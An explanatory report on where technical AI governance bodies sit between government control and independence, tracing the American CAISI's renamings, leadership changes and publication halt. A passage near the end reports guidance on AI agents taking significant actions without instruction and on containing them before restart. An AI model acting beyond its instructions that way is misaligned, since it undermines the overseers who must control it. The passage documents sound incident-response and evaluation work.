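# Close to government or independent: where to place technical AI governance organisations

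## What do "close to government" and "independent" mean for an AI governance organisation?

Technical AI governance is technical work that helps people decide how to govern AI or carry out their decisions. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) summarises it as the tools that make governance enforceable, including measurement, audits, monitoring of computing power and controlled access to models.

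Most technical AI governance work falls into four jobs. Evaluators give AI models tasks to see what they do, for instance whether they can help someone write malware or plan a biological attack. Other researchers design verification methods, which let one party check another's claim about a model or a data centre. Some specialists advise on thresholds, the points at which extra duties begin to apply. For example, a Biden-era executive order required developers to report models trained with more than certain amounts of computing power. Others draft standards, the written procedures that tell companies how to test or document a model.

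All of these jobs depend on companies, which hold the models, or on governments, which hold classified intelligence and the power to make rules. An organisation close to either can see more and may get a hearing sooner, but closeness also gives that company or government more ways to influence what the organisation studies and publishes. "Close to government" and "independent" each cover several separate arrangements, so an organisation can easily be close in one respect and distant in another, although people in AI policy often talk as if the two phrases marked the ends of a single line.

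### Where the organisations sit

An organisation is closest to government when it is a unit of government itself. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and seven jurisdictions had something similar by the time Araujo, Fort and Guest compared them in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The British body is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Araujo and colleagues group these two with Japan's institute because all three were technical bodies inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their staff could test a model and report the results to a minister, but they could not order a company to change it. The EU AI Office also tests models, but it regulates the whole AI market in the European Union.

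A federally funded research and development centre, or FFRDC, is one step further from government. A non-government operator runs it, a US federal sponsor provides most of its funding, and its staff get unusual access to government information. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation known for its early work on nuclear strategy, operates several. University centres, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, are outside government but part of another large institution. Think tanks like the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) publish research for policymakers but belong to neither a government nor a larger institution.

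Private evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research test AI models. Their most important relationships are often with AI companies, because companies decide who may examine an unreleased model. Advocacy groups work openly for particular policy changes. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) describes new arrivals in the US capital, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had just announced in a job listing that it planned to "become one of the major players influencing AI policy".

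The last type is the temporary expert panel, for which one or more governments gather specialists to answer a question, who then go back to their ordinary jobs. The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote with the backing of more than 30 countries, comes close to this type, although it has appeared more than once.

### The parts of proximity and independence

Proximity has four parts: legal place, information access, staff and regular contact. Legal place is the formal tie: whether the organisation belongs to a ministry, works for one under contract or has no tie at all. Information access is what officials or companies let its staff see, from classified reports to unreleased models. Staff matter because officials on secondment and researchers who used to work at an AI company bring their contacts and habits. Regular contact is who talks to whom and how often. An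 outsider can have plenty of contact without any legal place in government. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a private group that launched in August 2023, told Matsakis two months later that it had met two dozen lawmakers.

Independence also has four parts, all concerning control over the organisation: who appoints and can dismiss its director, who provides and can withdraw its funding, who chooses the questions it studies, and who decides whether and when to publish its findings and what to leave out. An organisation is independent to the extent that it makes these choices itself, or that whoever makes them has no stake in the result.

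That someone can be a university as well as a minister or a donor. In 2024 Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that had done early work on AI risk. Wallsten takes the closure as evidence that institutional politics can end a university centre. One closure is weak evidence for a general rule about universities, but it does show that academic freedom for individual scholars doesn't protect the centre that employs them.

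### How the parts come apart

UK AISI is legally part of the British state, while the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, belongs to no government. As of 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues, UK AISI had about £100 million until 2030 and dozens of researchers. IAPS started publishing in September 2023 with funding from Rethink Priorities, another think tank. The year before, Open Philanthropy, a foundation largely funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given Rethink Priorities $2.7 million to study AI governance.

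No minister could dismiss the head of IAPS or hold back one of its papers, but its budget came from a single foundation through a single intermediary. The government unit could expect funding for several more years. Which of the two was more independent depends on whether the concern is influence from ministers or from donors. Matsakis reported no case of Open Philanthropy telling IAPS what to write, but legal separation did not remove the sponsor's ability to apply pressure.

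The table compares eight organisations on the same questions. The information on the four public bodies comes from Araujo and colleagues, and the information on the four private ones comes from Matsakis. Each row describes the organisation at the date shown, and several names, budgets and mandates have changed since.

| Organisation | Legal place | Who paid | Contact with decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
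| UK AISI, 2024 | Unit of the British government | Government: about £100 million until 2030 | Tests models and advises; no regulatory powers |
| CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute), 2024 | Unit of the US Commerce Department | Government: $10 million for 2024/25 | Tests models and develops standards; no regulatory powers |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Amount unclear | Tests models and develops standards; no regulatory powers |
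| EU AI Office, 2024 | Part of the European Commission | EU: €46.5 million to set up | Regulates AI and tests models |
| IAPS, 2023 | Private think tank | Rethink Priorities, with money from Open Philanthropy | Publishes research on risks from advanced AI |
| ARI, 2023 | Private advocacy group | Its co-founder, Eric Gastfriend, alone | Aims to influence US policy |
| AIPI, 2023 | Private policy group | Anonymous donors in technology and finance | Had met two dozen lawmakers; planned formal lobbying |
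| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Private nonprofit | Open Philanthropy, among others | Had just registered its first federal lobbyist |

ARI is the most independent organisation in the table on one measure, because nobody outside the group could cut off its funding. But that independence is worth less because its funder also ran the group, which he had founded to change policy, so he had a stake in its findings. AIPI's donors were anonymous, so lawmakers had no way to allow for their interests.

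Who controls an organisation's research questions and publications is harder to see from outside than its budget, but probably matters more to readers of its reports. An organisation with an unconditional annual grant can be freer than one with a ten-year contract that requires the client to approve every draft.

### Does sitting closer bring more influence?

Political scientists studied the position of advisers long before AI was a policy subject. In 1995 John Halligan introduced the idea of a policy advisory system, meaning all of a government's sources of advice, considered together. Earlier models mostly sorted advisers by whether they worked inside or outside government. Halligan also considered how much control government has over each adviser.

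Craft and Howlett (2013), in *The dual dynamics of policy advisory systems*, reproduce his scheme, which has three locations (the public service, other bodies inside government, and bodies outside), each divided into high and low government control. Private firms and non-governmental organisations on contract are outside government but under high control, whereas trade unions and interest groups are outside and under low control. Legislatures and statutory authorities are inside government but under low control. On this scheme an FFRDC would probably go with the contractors, even if its operator is private.

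Halligan's scheme assumes that insiders have more say over decisions than outsiders because governments can control them more easily. Craft and Howlett doubt that this still holds, and they point to two trends. One is externalisation, in which governments take much more advice than before from consultants, think tanks and commissions. The other is politicisation, in which partisan considerations influence the advice that officials and political staff give from inside. The older view placed neutral technical experts near the minister and self-interested parties further away. If an outside consultant supplies the technical analysis while an aide inside government supplies the political advice, an adviser's location is a poor guide to the kind of advice they give.

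*Policy formulation, governance shifts and policy influence* (Craft and Howlett, 2012) proposes treating influence "more as a product of content than location". Their 2013 paper applies this idea by sorting advisers according to whether their advice concerns the substance of a policy or the process of making it, and whether it serves a short-term or long-term need. This puts think tanks and academic advisers in the same category as statistical agencies and senior departmental officials, since all of them supply long-term, substantive advice. On this view, influence is decided by how well the advice fits the issue at hand.

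This is somewhat encouraging for AI organisations. A think tank with a workable method for verifying limits on AI training could matter a great deal to officials negotiating an agreement, wherever the think tank is based. But an organisation's location affects the content of its advice, which weakens the argument. An analyst who has seen classified reports, or tested a model before its release, can give advice that an outsider cannot, and can often give it the same day. Proximity may well still matter a lot, though less directly than in the older models.

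Craft and Howlett give good reasons to think that location alone is a poor predictor of influence, but they do not measure how poor. They rely on case studies and earlier work, and their 2012 article ends with hypotheses for others to test. Later work has moved away from treating control as simply a matter of degree. Marciano and Craft (2023), in *Theorising policy advisory system management*, distinguish four ways in which governments handle their advisers: authoritative, dependent, laissez-faire and absent. The dependent form is relevant to AI, where a government may rely on testers it neither employs nor directs.

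### What makes advice usable

Influence also depends on how the audience judges the advice. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied how research reached decision-makers in four fields: water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They found that information needs three qualities: salience, credibility and legitimacy.

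Information is salient if it is relevant to a choice the decision-maker is facing at the time. It is credible if its audience thinks it meets scientific and technical standards, and legitimate if they think the process that produced it was fair and took account of the views and interests of those concerned. All three depend on who is judging, so a ministry can find a report credible that its critics dismiss. Most decision-makers cannot check the science, so they judge credibility by who took part, how the work was done and whether the organisation has been right before.

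Cash and colleagues argue that information fails if its salience, credibility or legitimacy falls below some minimum, however strong the other two are. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, was mostly ignored by the countries it was meant to serve because its questions held little interest for them. The early Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change worked hard to be credible, using peer review and carefully vetting participants, but developing countries complained that it included too few of their scientists. An AI testing body could fail in the same way if its experts came only from leading companies and security agencies.

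Efforts to raise one quality often lower another. Involving decision-makers makes researchers more likely to answer the right questions, but it can make the science look politically influenced. Keeping them out protects the appearance of rigour, but researchers then risk working on something nobody needs. This is the choice between proximity and independence, but those terms leave out legitimacy, which neither position guarantees. A secluded panel can exclude the people a decision affects just as easily as a ministry can.

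Dividing the work into stages can ease the tension between closeness and independence. The US National Assessment of Climate Change began with regional groups of interested parties, who helped set its agenda, and only later handed the analysis to a narrower set of experts. An AI institute could likewise let officials choose the question and then keep them away from the results until publication.

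The fields Cash and colleagues studied all concern the environment and natural resources, and none involves a handful of companies that own the thing under study. However, *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World* (Cash and Belloy, 2020) revisits their framework in light of digital change and "post-truth" politics and tentatively finds it still useful.

### Boundary organisations

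Some organisations try to work on both sides at once. David Guston, a scholar of science policy, calls them boundary organisations. *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science* (Guston, 1999) developed the idea by combining sociological work on how scientists draw and defend the line between science and everything else with principal-agent theory from economics. That theory studies how one party (the principal) gets another (the agent) to act on its behalf when the principal cannot watch everything the agent does. A boundary organisation is an agent with two principals, one in science and one in politics.

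The Belfer Center's *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, from a December 1999 meeting, sets out Guston's three conditions for a boundary organisation. First, it gives both sides something each can use for its own purposes, as a patent can establish a scientist's priority and help a politician measure what research produces. Second, people from both sides take part, along with professionals who mediate between them. Third, it answers separately to each side. The organisation is stable because it has to satisfy both sides, so it does not need to shut either out.

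The closest parallel to AI among the workshop's cases is the Health Effects Institute, which supports and reviews research relevant to air pollution regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry fund it jointly. Neither is neutral, but their interests conflict, so the institute would lose the confidence of one if a finding too obviously pleased the other. The first AI safety institutes, by contrast, answered formally to government alone while working closely with the companies whose models they tested, and critics quoted by Araujo and colleagues feared that close relations with industry might affect their impartiality.

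Guston offered the workshop as a plausibility probe, a search for organisations that fit the description, and left a formal test for later. The workshop showed that such organisations exist and that some of them last, but it did not compare them with ordinary agencies or think tanks to see whose advice decision-makers used more.

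## What can an organisation inside government do that an outsider cannot?

An organisation inside government can read secret information that outsiders may see only with official permission. It can also test AI models before their release under government agreements, hear about decisions early, help write official documents and bring other agencies together. Outsiders can sometimes do some of these things, so the advantage of being inside depends on how hard each is to do from outside, and secret information is the hardest to get.

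### How clearance works

Officials classify information by formally marking it as secret to protect national security. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out a single system for classifying and protecting it across the US government. *Executive Order 12968* sets three conditions for seeing it.

To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, which requires a background investigation and a finding by an agency head that they are eligible. They must also have a need to know, meaning that their work requires that particular information. A physicist with a clearance for nuclear weapons work can't browse intelligence about foreign hackers. They must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, which an official pamphlet hosted by The Black Vault, an online archive, describes as a contract. If someone breaks it, the government can take civil or administrative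 action against them.

An outside organisation needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, before any of its employees can see classified material, and it can't apply for one itself. A government contracting office or an already cleared main contractor has to sponsor it, according to *Submitting a Sponsorship Request External*, guidance from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The sponsor must show that the organisation needs the information to carry out a classified contract. *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, a guide on a job site for cleared workers, adds that a sponsor can act while the organisation is still bidding for the work.

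When a cleared person wants to publish, officials first check the manuscript for secrets. People who have had access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit their manuscripts for this check even after they leave the job.

These rules leave a few routes for outsiders. Employees of a cleared contractor can hold clearances, as can the staff of an FFRDC, whose main sponsor is a federal agency. An academic can join the government temporarily while their university keeps paying them. According to The IT Law Wiki, agencies can also waive the need to know for historical researchers and some former senior officials, but this is little help to someone who wants to check the government's current view of an AI model. A think tank funded by foundation grants usually has no classified contract, so it has no sponsor for clearances, however expert its staff are.

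### Why some AI tests depend on it

A tester has to know the correct answers to judge whether a model gives correct help with a nuclear weapon. The Atomic Energy Act treats weapon design information as secret by default, even when a private researcher produces it, so a tester without a security clearance could question a model but would have no reliable way to check its answers.

The case for working inside government is weaker for biology and cyber. Much of the relevant biology is in journals, and outsiders can write good tests from it. But government specialists may know more about which steps have defeated real weapons programmes, and a detailed test with its answers could help an attacker. For cyber tests, outsiders can use software flaws that are already public. Intelligence agencies also know about undisclosed flaws and what foreign hackers can already do, so they can better judge whether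 a model adds anything to those abilities.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments (Nextgov, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026).

### Other benefits of working inside

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked at CAISI from April 2024 to January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Stanford lent him to the government at its own expense, which he thought was one of his main qualifications. *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025) describes how the institute came about and what it did.

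In 2023 the Biden administration negotiated voluntary commitments with leading AI companies, which agreed to let the government test their newest models before release. The tests would mostly cover national security risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The administration then created the institute to design and run them. Congress never authorised or funded it, so its money came from what Reich calls "couch change" in the Commerce Department's budget. In the summer of 2024 it had about 20 to 25 staff, who worked on the science of testing, the tests themselves, agreements with companies, and spreading safety practices in the US and abroad.

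Reich thinks the companies agreed easily to pre-deployment access because it suited them. They could say that somebody else had checked their models, which might also help with liability after a disaster. He worried that people would take a government test as a safety certificate, and the staff kept repeating that they tested only for a few specific risks. If he is right about the companies' motives, government access depended on their continued interest in giving it. No company had withdrawn by the time he left.

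CAISI's access to models had grown by May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, which let CAISI test whether a model could answer dangerous requests it would normally refuse. Companies also give some private evaluators early access, but CAISI can combine that access with classified testing and draw on specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce.

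Insiders can also help write agreements and policy. Reich's institute had no power to make rules, but its staff worked out detailed agreements on how the government would get models and when it would share results. Reich also mentions Ben Buchanan, who worked at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, before he joined the White House and became one of the main architects of the October 2023 executive order on AI. Buchanan had to move inside to have that role, although RAND also contributed to the order from outside.

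Officials can convene people who would be less likely to come for a think tank. In November 2024 the institute helped to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten government members. At home, CAISI is working with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for federal agencies, to test AI tools before agencies use them. They plan to produce guidelines and checklists for other agencies to adopt, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. An outside organisation could write an equally good checklist but would have to persuade each agency to use it.

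### Which tests should government run itself?

These advantages don't mean that government should run every test. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to decide how much it should do, based on nine auditing regimes in risky US industries. The paper splits an audit into three jobs: developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. A public body might do all three, as in aviation, or leave most of the work to private auditors and check the auditors, as with radio equipment.

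Their logic has three steps:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. An audit is critical if it involves sensitive information, if developers' claims are expensive to verify, if the risks are uncertain, or if people outside the company could suffer serious harm. The more critical it is, the stronger the case for a public body or an auditor that one appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could build them. This counts for more when the audit is less critical.
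3. Choose a suitable auditor for each of the three jobs.

The table applies the logic to two invented tests.

| Question | Can a model help someone attack the software that runs a power grid? | Does an office chatbot answer staff questions about leave correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information sensitive? | Yes, if the test uses undisclosed software flaws | No, the answers are in the staff handbook |
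| Is checking expensive? | Yes, testers need a version without safeguards and an isolated network | No, a clerk could do it |
| Are the risks uncertain? | Yes, and there are few settled standards | Not very |
| Could outsiders suffer serious harm? | Yes, through a blackout | Hardly, since staff can ask again |
| Who can do the work? | Agencies know the threats, and companies know the models | Many private firms |
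| Result | A public body develops the test, collects the evidence and judges it, perhaps with contractors' help | A private firm builds and runs the test, and a public body checks the firm |

Stein and colleagues recommend much the same for AI. They want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private evaluators, under public oversight, could do most tests that look only at a model's answers. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this, whereas Reich worked with a couple of dozen people.

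An important weakness of the proposal is that Stein and colleagues, as they acknowledge, did not measure whether the nine regimes worked. They found that public bodies tend to be more involved where audits are more critical, and they assume that good regimes match auditors to risks this way. The assumption is reasonable, but an arrangement can be common and still work badly.

The logic also treats a public body as one of the most independent auditors available. That is true if the worry is the developer's influence, but a government may want to use the capability it is testing, and the three steps don't account for that interest. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the real value of the government's review of new models is a head start on what is coming, including offensive cyber capabilities.

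Practice since 2024 has only loosely followed the proposal by Stein and colleagues. CAISI, a public body, does fairly routine testing with GSA, which is perhaps sensible because the tests take place in real federal offices. Chemical weapons risk looks like a critical subject, but in October 2026 a private company, Scale AI, published a chemistry benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that it had produced through a partnership with CAISI, by then using the name CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The proposal allows for joint development, so this fits it better than it might seem.

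The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues for a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims still depend on tests run by AI companies or by testers they choose. If that is right, giving the less critical tests to private firms would not make the testing independent unless someone other than the AI companies chose and paid those firms.

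### Executive Order 14409

The United States has since given its most sensitive cyber assessments to security agencies. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June, and section 3 contains its main provisions on new models.

Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days, before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Those partners get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure, so the government can get access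 well before a public release. Section 3 rules out using its provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that a draft had allowed up to 90 days. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

Being inside government does not guarantee an organisation a say in a particular decision. The order does not mention CAISI, and the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, has only a consulting role through its standards agency. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, even though CAISI already had agreements with developers and experience of testing their models.

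The White House announced in early August that the framework was finished, but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, which most other people with an interest in the rules did not see. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the matter by September.

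*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US lawmakers, notes that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could cover too few models, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. But "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks companies probably comply because resisting would be worse for them, and notes that an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days that summer.

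Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026) proposes two changes to the process. Liu mainly objects that the NSA both helps to set the test and decides who has passed it. She would have FFRDCs such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory run the assessments and report whether a model exceeds the threshold, falls short of it or cannot be placed on either side, though the NSA director would still make the decision. She also wants the government's standards agency to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order sets none, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation qualifies. In August, De Mooy put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100.

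The Federation of American Scientists memo puts the first-year cost of the assessments at roughly $30 million to $75 million, and gives CAISI's small budget as one reason not to use CAISI instead. The memo calls FFRDCs independent because AI developers don't pay them, but the Defense Department would, and the NSA is part of that department. The plan would usefully separate the testers from the companies and from the office that wrote the test, but the testers' sponsor would still have a stake in the outcome. Their reports would also be classified, so the public could not verify the improvement. Published criteria for partners would cost about $2.5 million, and anyone could check them.

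### How much useful evidence is classified?

Nobody outside government can say what share of the useful evidence about AI is classified, but much of it clearly isn't. Before the order set up any classified cyber assessment, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit serious software flaws, and SiliconANGLE reports the company's claim that the model had found thousands of them. Scale's chemistry benchmark is also public. Semafor argues more broadly that private companies know much more about AI safety than the government does.

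Much of what outsiders can't see is commercially confidential rather than classified. Even a researcher with the highest clearance has no right to test an unreleased model unless the company that owns it agrees. A clearance helps most with weapons knowledge, intelligence on what attackers can already do, and the government's own thresholds. Someone studying how models behave in ordinary use, or how to audit a company's safety procedures, would probably gain very little from one.

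Some of what is now secret could probably be public. De Mooy notes that for decades the government published technical thresholds for export controls, such as the length of encryption keys, but kept its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review of an AI model. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* makes a similar comparison with drug approval and vehicle safety, where courts, journalists and independent experts can eventually review the records.

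In return for these gains, a cleared analyst gives up some freedom to speak. Suppose she learns that a model has crossed the classified threshold, and a minister then says publicly that it is harmless. An uncleared critic can dispute this with public evidence. The analyst can't cite what she knows, and she may have to be careful even with public evidence, because repeating some claims and not others could confirm a secret. She can object inside government, where her access makes her more persuasive, but voters and most legislators won't hear her objection.

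Government staff can lose control of unclassified work too. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI within days of the order to stop publishing its model assessments.

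## What happened to the American and British AI testing institutes?

Three years after Britain and the United States announced their AI testing institutes, the British one, UK AISI, was still publishing technical work, and its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister. The American one, CAISI, had been renamed twice, had no permanent director and had largely stopped publishing its assessments of AI models.

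Announcements, web pages and published reports document part of CAISI's story. The rest, including nearly everything about motives, comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

### CAISI's founding and new mission

The Biden administration put the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. NIST does not regulate, and companies were used to working with it, so it suited an institute that depended on their cooperation. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic policy aide in Biden's White House. By December 2024 more than 280 organisations had joined the institute's consortium, according to the EA Crux Project's online wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*.

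President Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, and Kelly left a few weeks later. In February, Axios and other outlets reported that NIST planned to dismiss up to about 500 recently hired employees and that the institute would lose many of its staff. New federal employees have weak protection against dismissal, and most of the institute's employees were new because it was little more than a year old. The institute continued to operate with a different purpose.

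In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that CAISI would help American companies innovate while keeping their systems secure.

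According to NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mandate as of late 2026 is to be the US government's main contact for AI companies, help write voluntary standards, assess foreign AI systems, and run unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also represent the United States abroad in opposing foreign regulation of American technology that it considers burdensome.

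CAISI's duty to defend American companies against foreign rules gives it a reason to find their models safe, so a foreign government could discount a favourable report even if the tests were sound. This matters less when CAISI measures something narrow, such as how many hacking tasks a model completes, because others can repeat the measurement.

CAISI nevertheless kept testing models. It evaluated several from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and NIST also lists joint work with UK AISI under the new name. In Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the summer of 2026, two unnamed sources said that CAISI was testing leading models and doing research much as it had under Biden. The article describes CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as their developers intend.

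### Three setbacks in three months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and left four days later. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that the White House asked him to resign and that some officials blamed the same feud. His quick departure is not in doubt, but both articles rely on unnamed sources for the explanation.

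His replacement resigned after a few months, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The replacement was apparently Chris Fall, whom Transformer describes as CAISI's leader that summer. Since then the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director.

CAISI's May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also cover joint research and tests after a model's release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreements build on earlier ones that CAISI had renegotiated to follow Lutnick's directions. Soon after CAISI announced the May agreements, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website without explanation. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished Executive Order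 14409, the June order on testing new models. Neither the Journal nor Transformer reports that the agreements themselves ended.

Hindustan Times reports that about a week after Trump signed the executive order, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together. In her quoted reply, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

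The pressure on CAISI in June came mainly from security officials who wanted more say over testing. Some of their colleagues resented this because they thought the executive order told a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo from the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats and left CAISI out. These events fit poorly with a common fear about CAISI's independence, that the government will soften its findings to please AI companies. OpenAI had publicly asked the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities, and its executives had discussed the importance of preserving CAISI with officials.

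OpenAI's support suggests that CAISI lost a contest with other parts of government, and that a government tester can lose its public voice even when the companies it tests want it to keep one. The support doesn't prove that CAISI was a tough examiner since, as Reich observed when he worked there, companies can benefit from saying that a government body has checked their models.

### What CAISI still published

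The halt was not complete. On 17 July CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI found that its general abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and that it was as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison, and they allowed it to help develop software attacks. But it seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

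The assessment gives American officials and companies a rough estimate of how far behind a Chinese competitor is, about six months in general ability and four in hacking. It also describes particular weaknesses for anyone thinking of using the model. The public lost this sort of information when CAISI stopped reporting.

Nobody has published the terms of the halt, so it is unclear why the GLM-5.2 assessment came out. Officials may have restricted only reports on American models, or they may have made an exception. They may also have relaxed the rule in July, with CAISI then having little it wanted to release, though AP's November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research makes this less likely. After the centre changed its name in the autumn, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the latest news on its official page.

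CAISI has also continued to publish guidance. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, take significant actions without being instructed to. The practices include checking that containment works before restarting an agent, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the guidance draws on CAISI's experience running secure tests of advanced models. The guidance includes some of what the testers learned, but doesn't show how any particular model behaved.

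AP compares CAISI with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. Buyers can use the results to choose a car, and manufacturers know that a bad result will become public. CAISI can't set binding standards, so publishing was one of the few ways it could pressure companies. Once it stopped publishing, it could still inform officials who chose to listen.

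### The Mythos and Fable decision

The export control order of June 2026 shut down Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the order allowed access only to citizens, and that Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5. The restriction tested whether CAISI's place in government gave it influence. On paper, the centre was very well placed, because its parent, the Commerce Department, formally made the decision and the centre's technical staff could examine the models.

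Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested "the model" days before it went offline, and that Fall had been briefed on its technical capabilities. But according to the article, the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department signed the restriction, seems to have had less influence than the others.

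Access was restored in a similar way. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the White House's first response to Mythos, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening its models. According to Transformer, CAISI also played only a marginal part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

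This is good evidence that an organisation's legal place in a department does not guarantee influence over that department's decisions. Of the four parts of proximity, CAISI had legal place and information access but not regular contact with the people who decided. But the evidence on how much its findings counted is weaker than it looks, because Transformer says only that the evaluations "seem to have had little influence", and CAISI's findings on the two models are not public. If CAISI had found the models dangerous, its advice would have agreed with the restriction, and an outsider could not tell whether the advice had led to it.

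There is also a limit to how much say a tester should have. CAISI could measure how well Mythos attacks computer systems. Elected leaders were entitled to weigh the political question of whether that danger justified cutting off foreign customers, and what doing so would cost Anthropic and American exports. CAISI's defenders can reasonably ask officials to consider the technical findings and explain their decision in light of them. The administration published neither the findings nor an explanation based on them.

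### Moves towards the White House

By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The apparent reason was an executive order, described by ExecutiveGov, that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

A more important change was in who ran CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick, the minister responsible for CAISI, had invited both men to help manage it about six months earlier, around April. If so, Cairncross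 was already helping to manage CAISI with Lutnick's consent when he told it to stop publishing in June.

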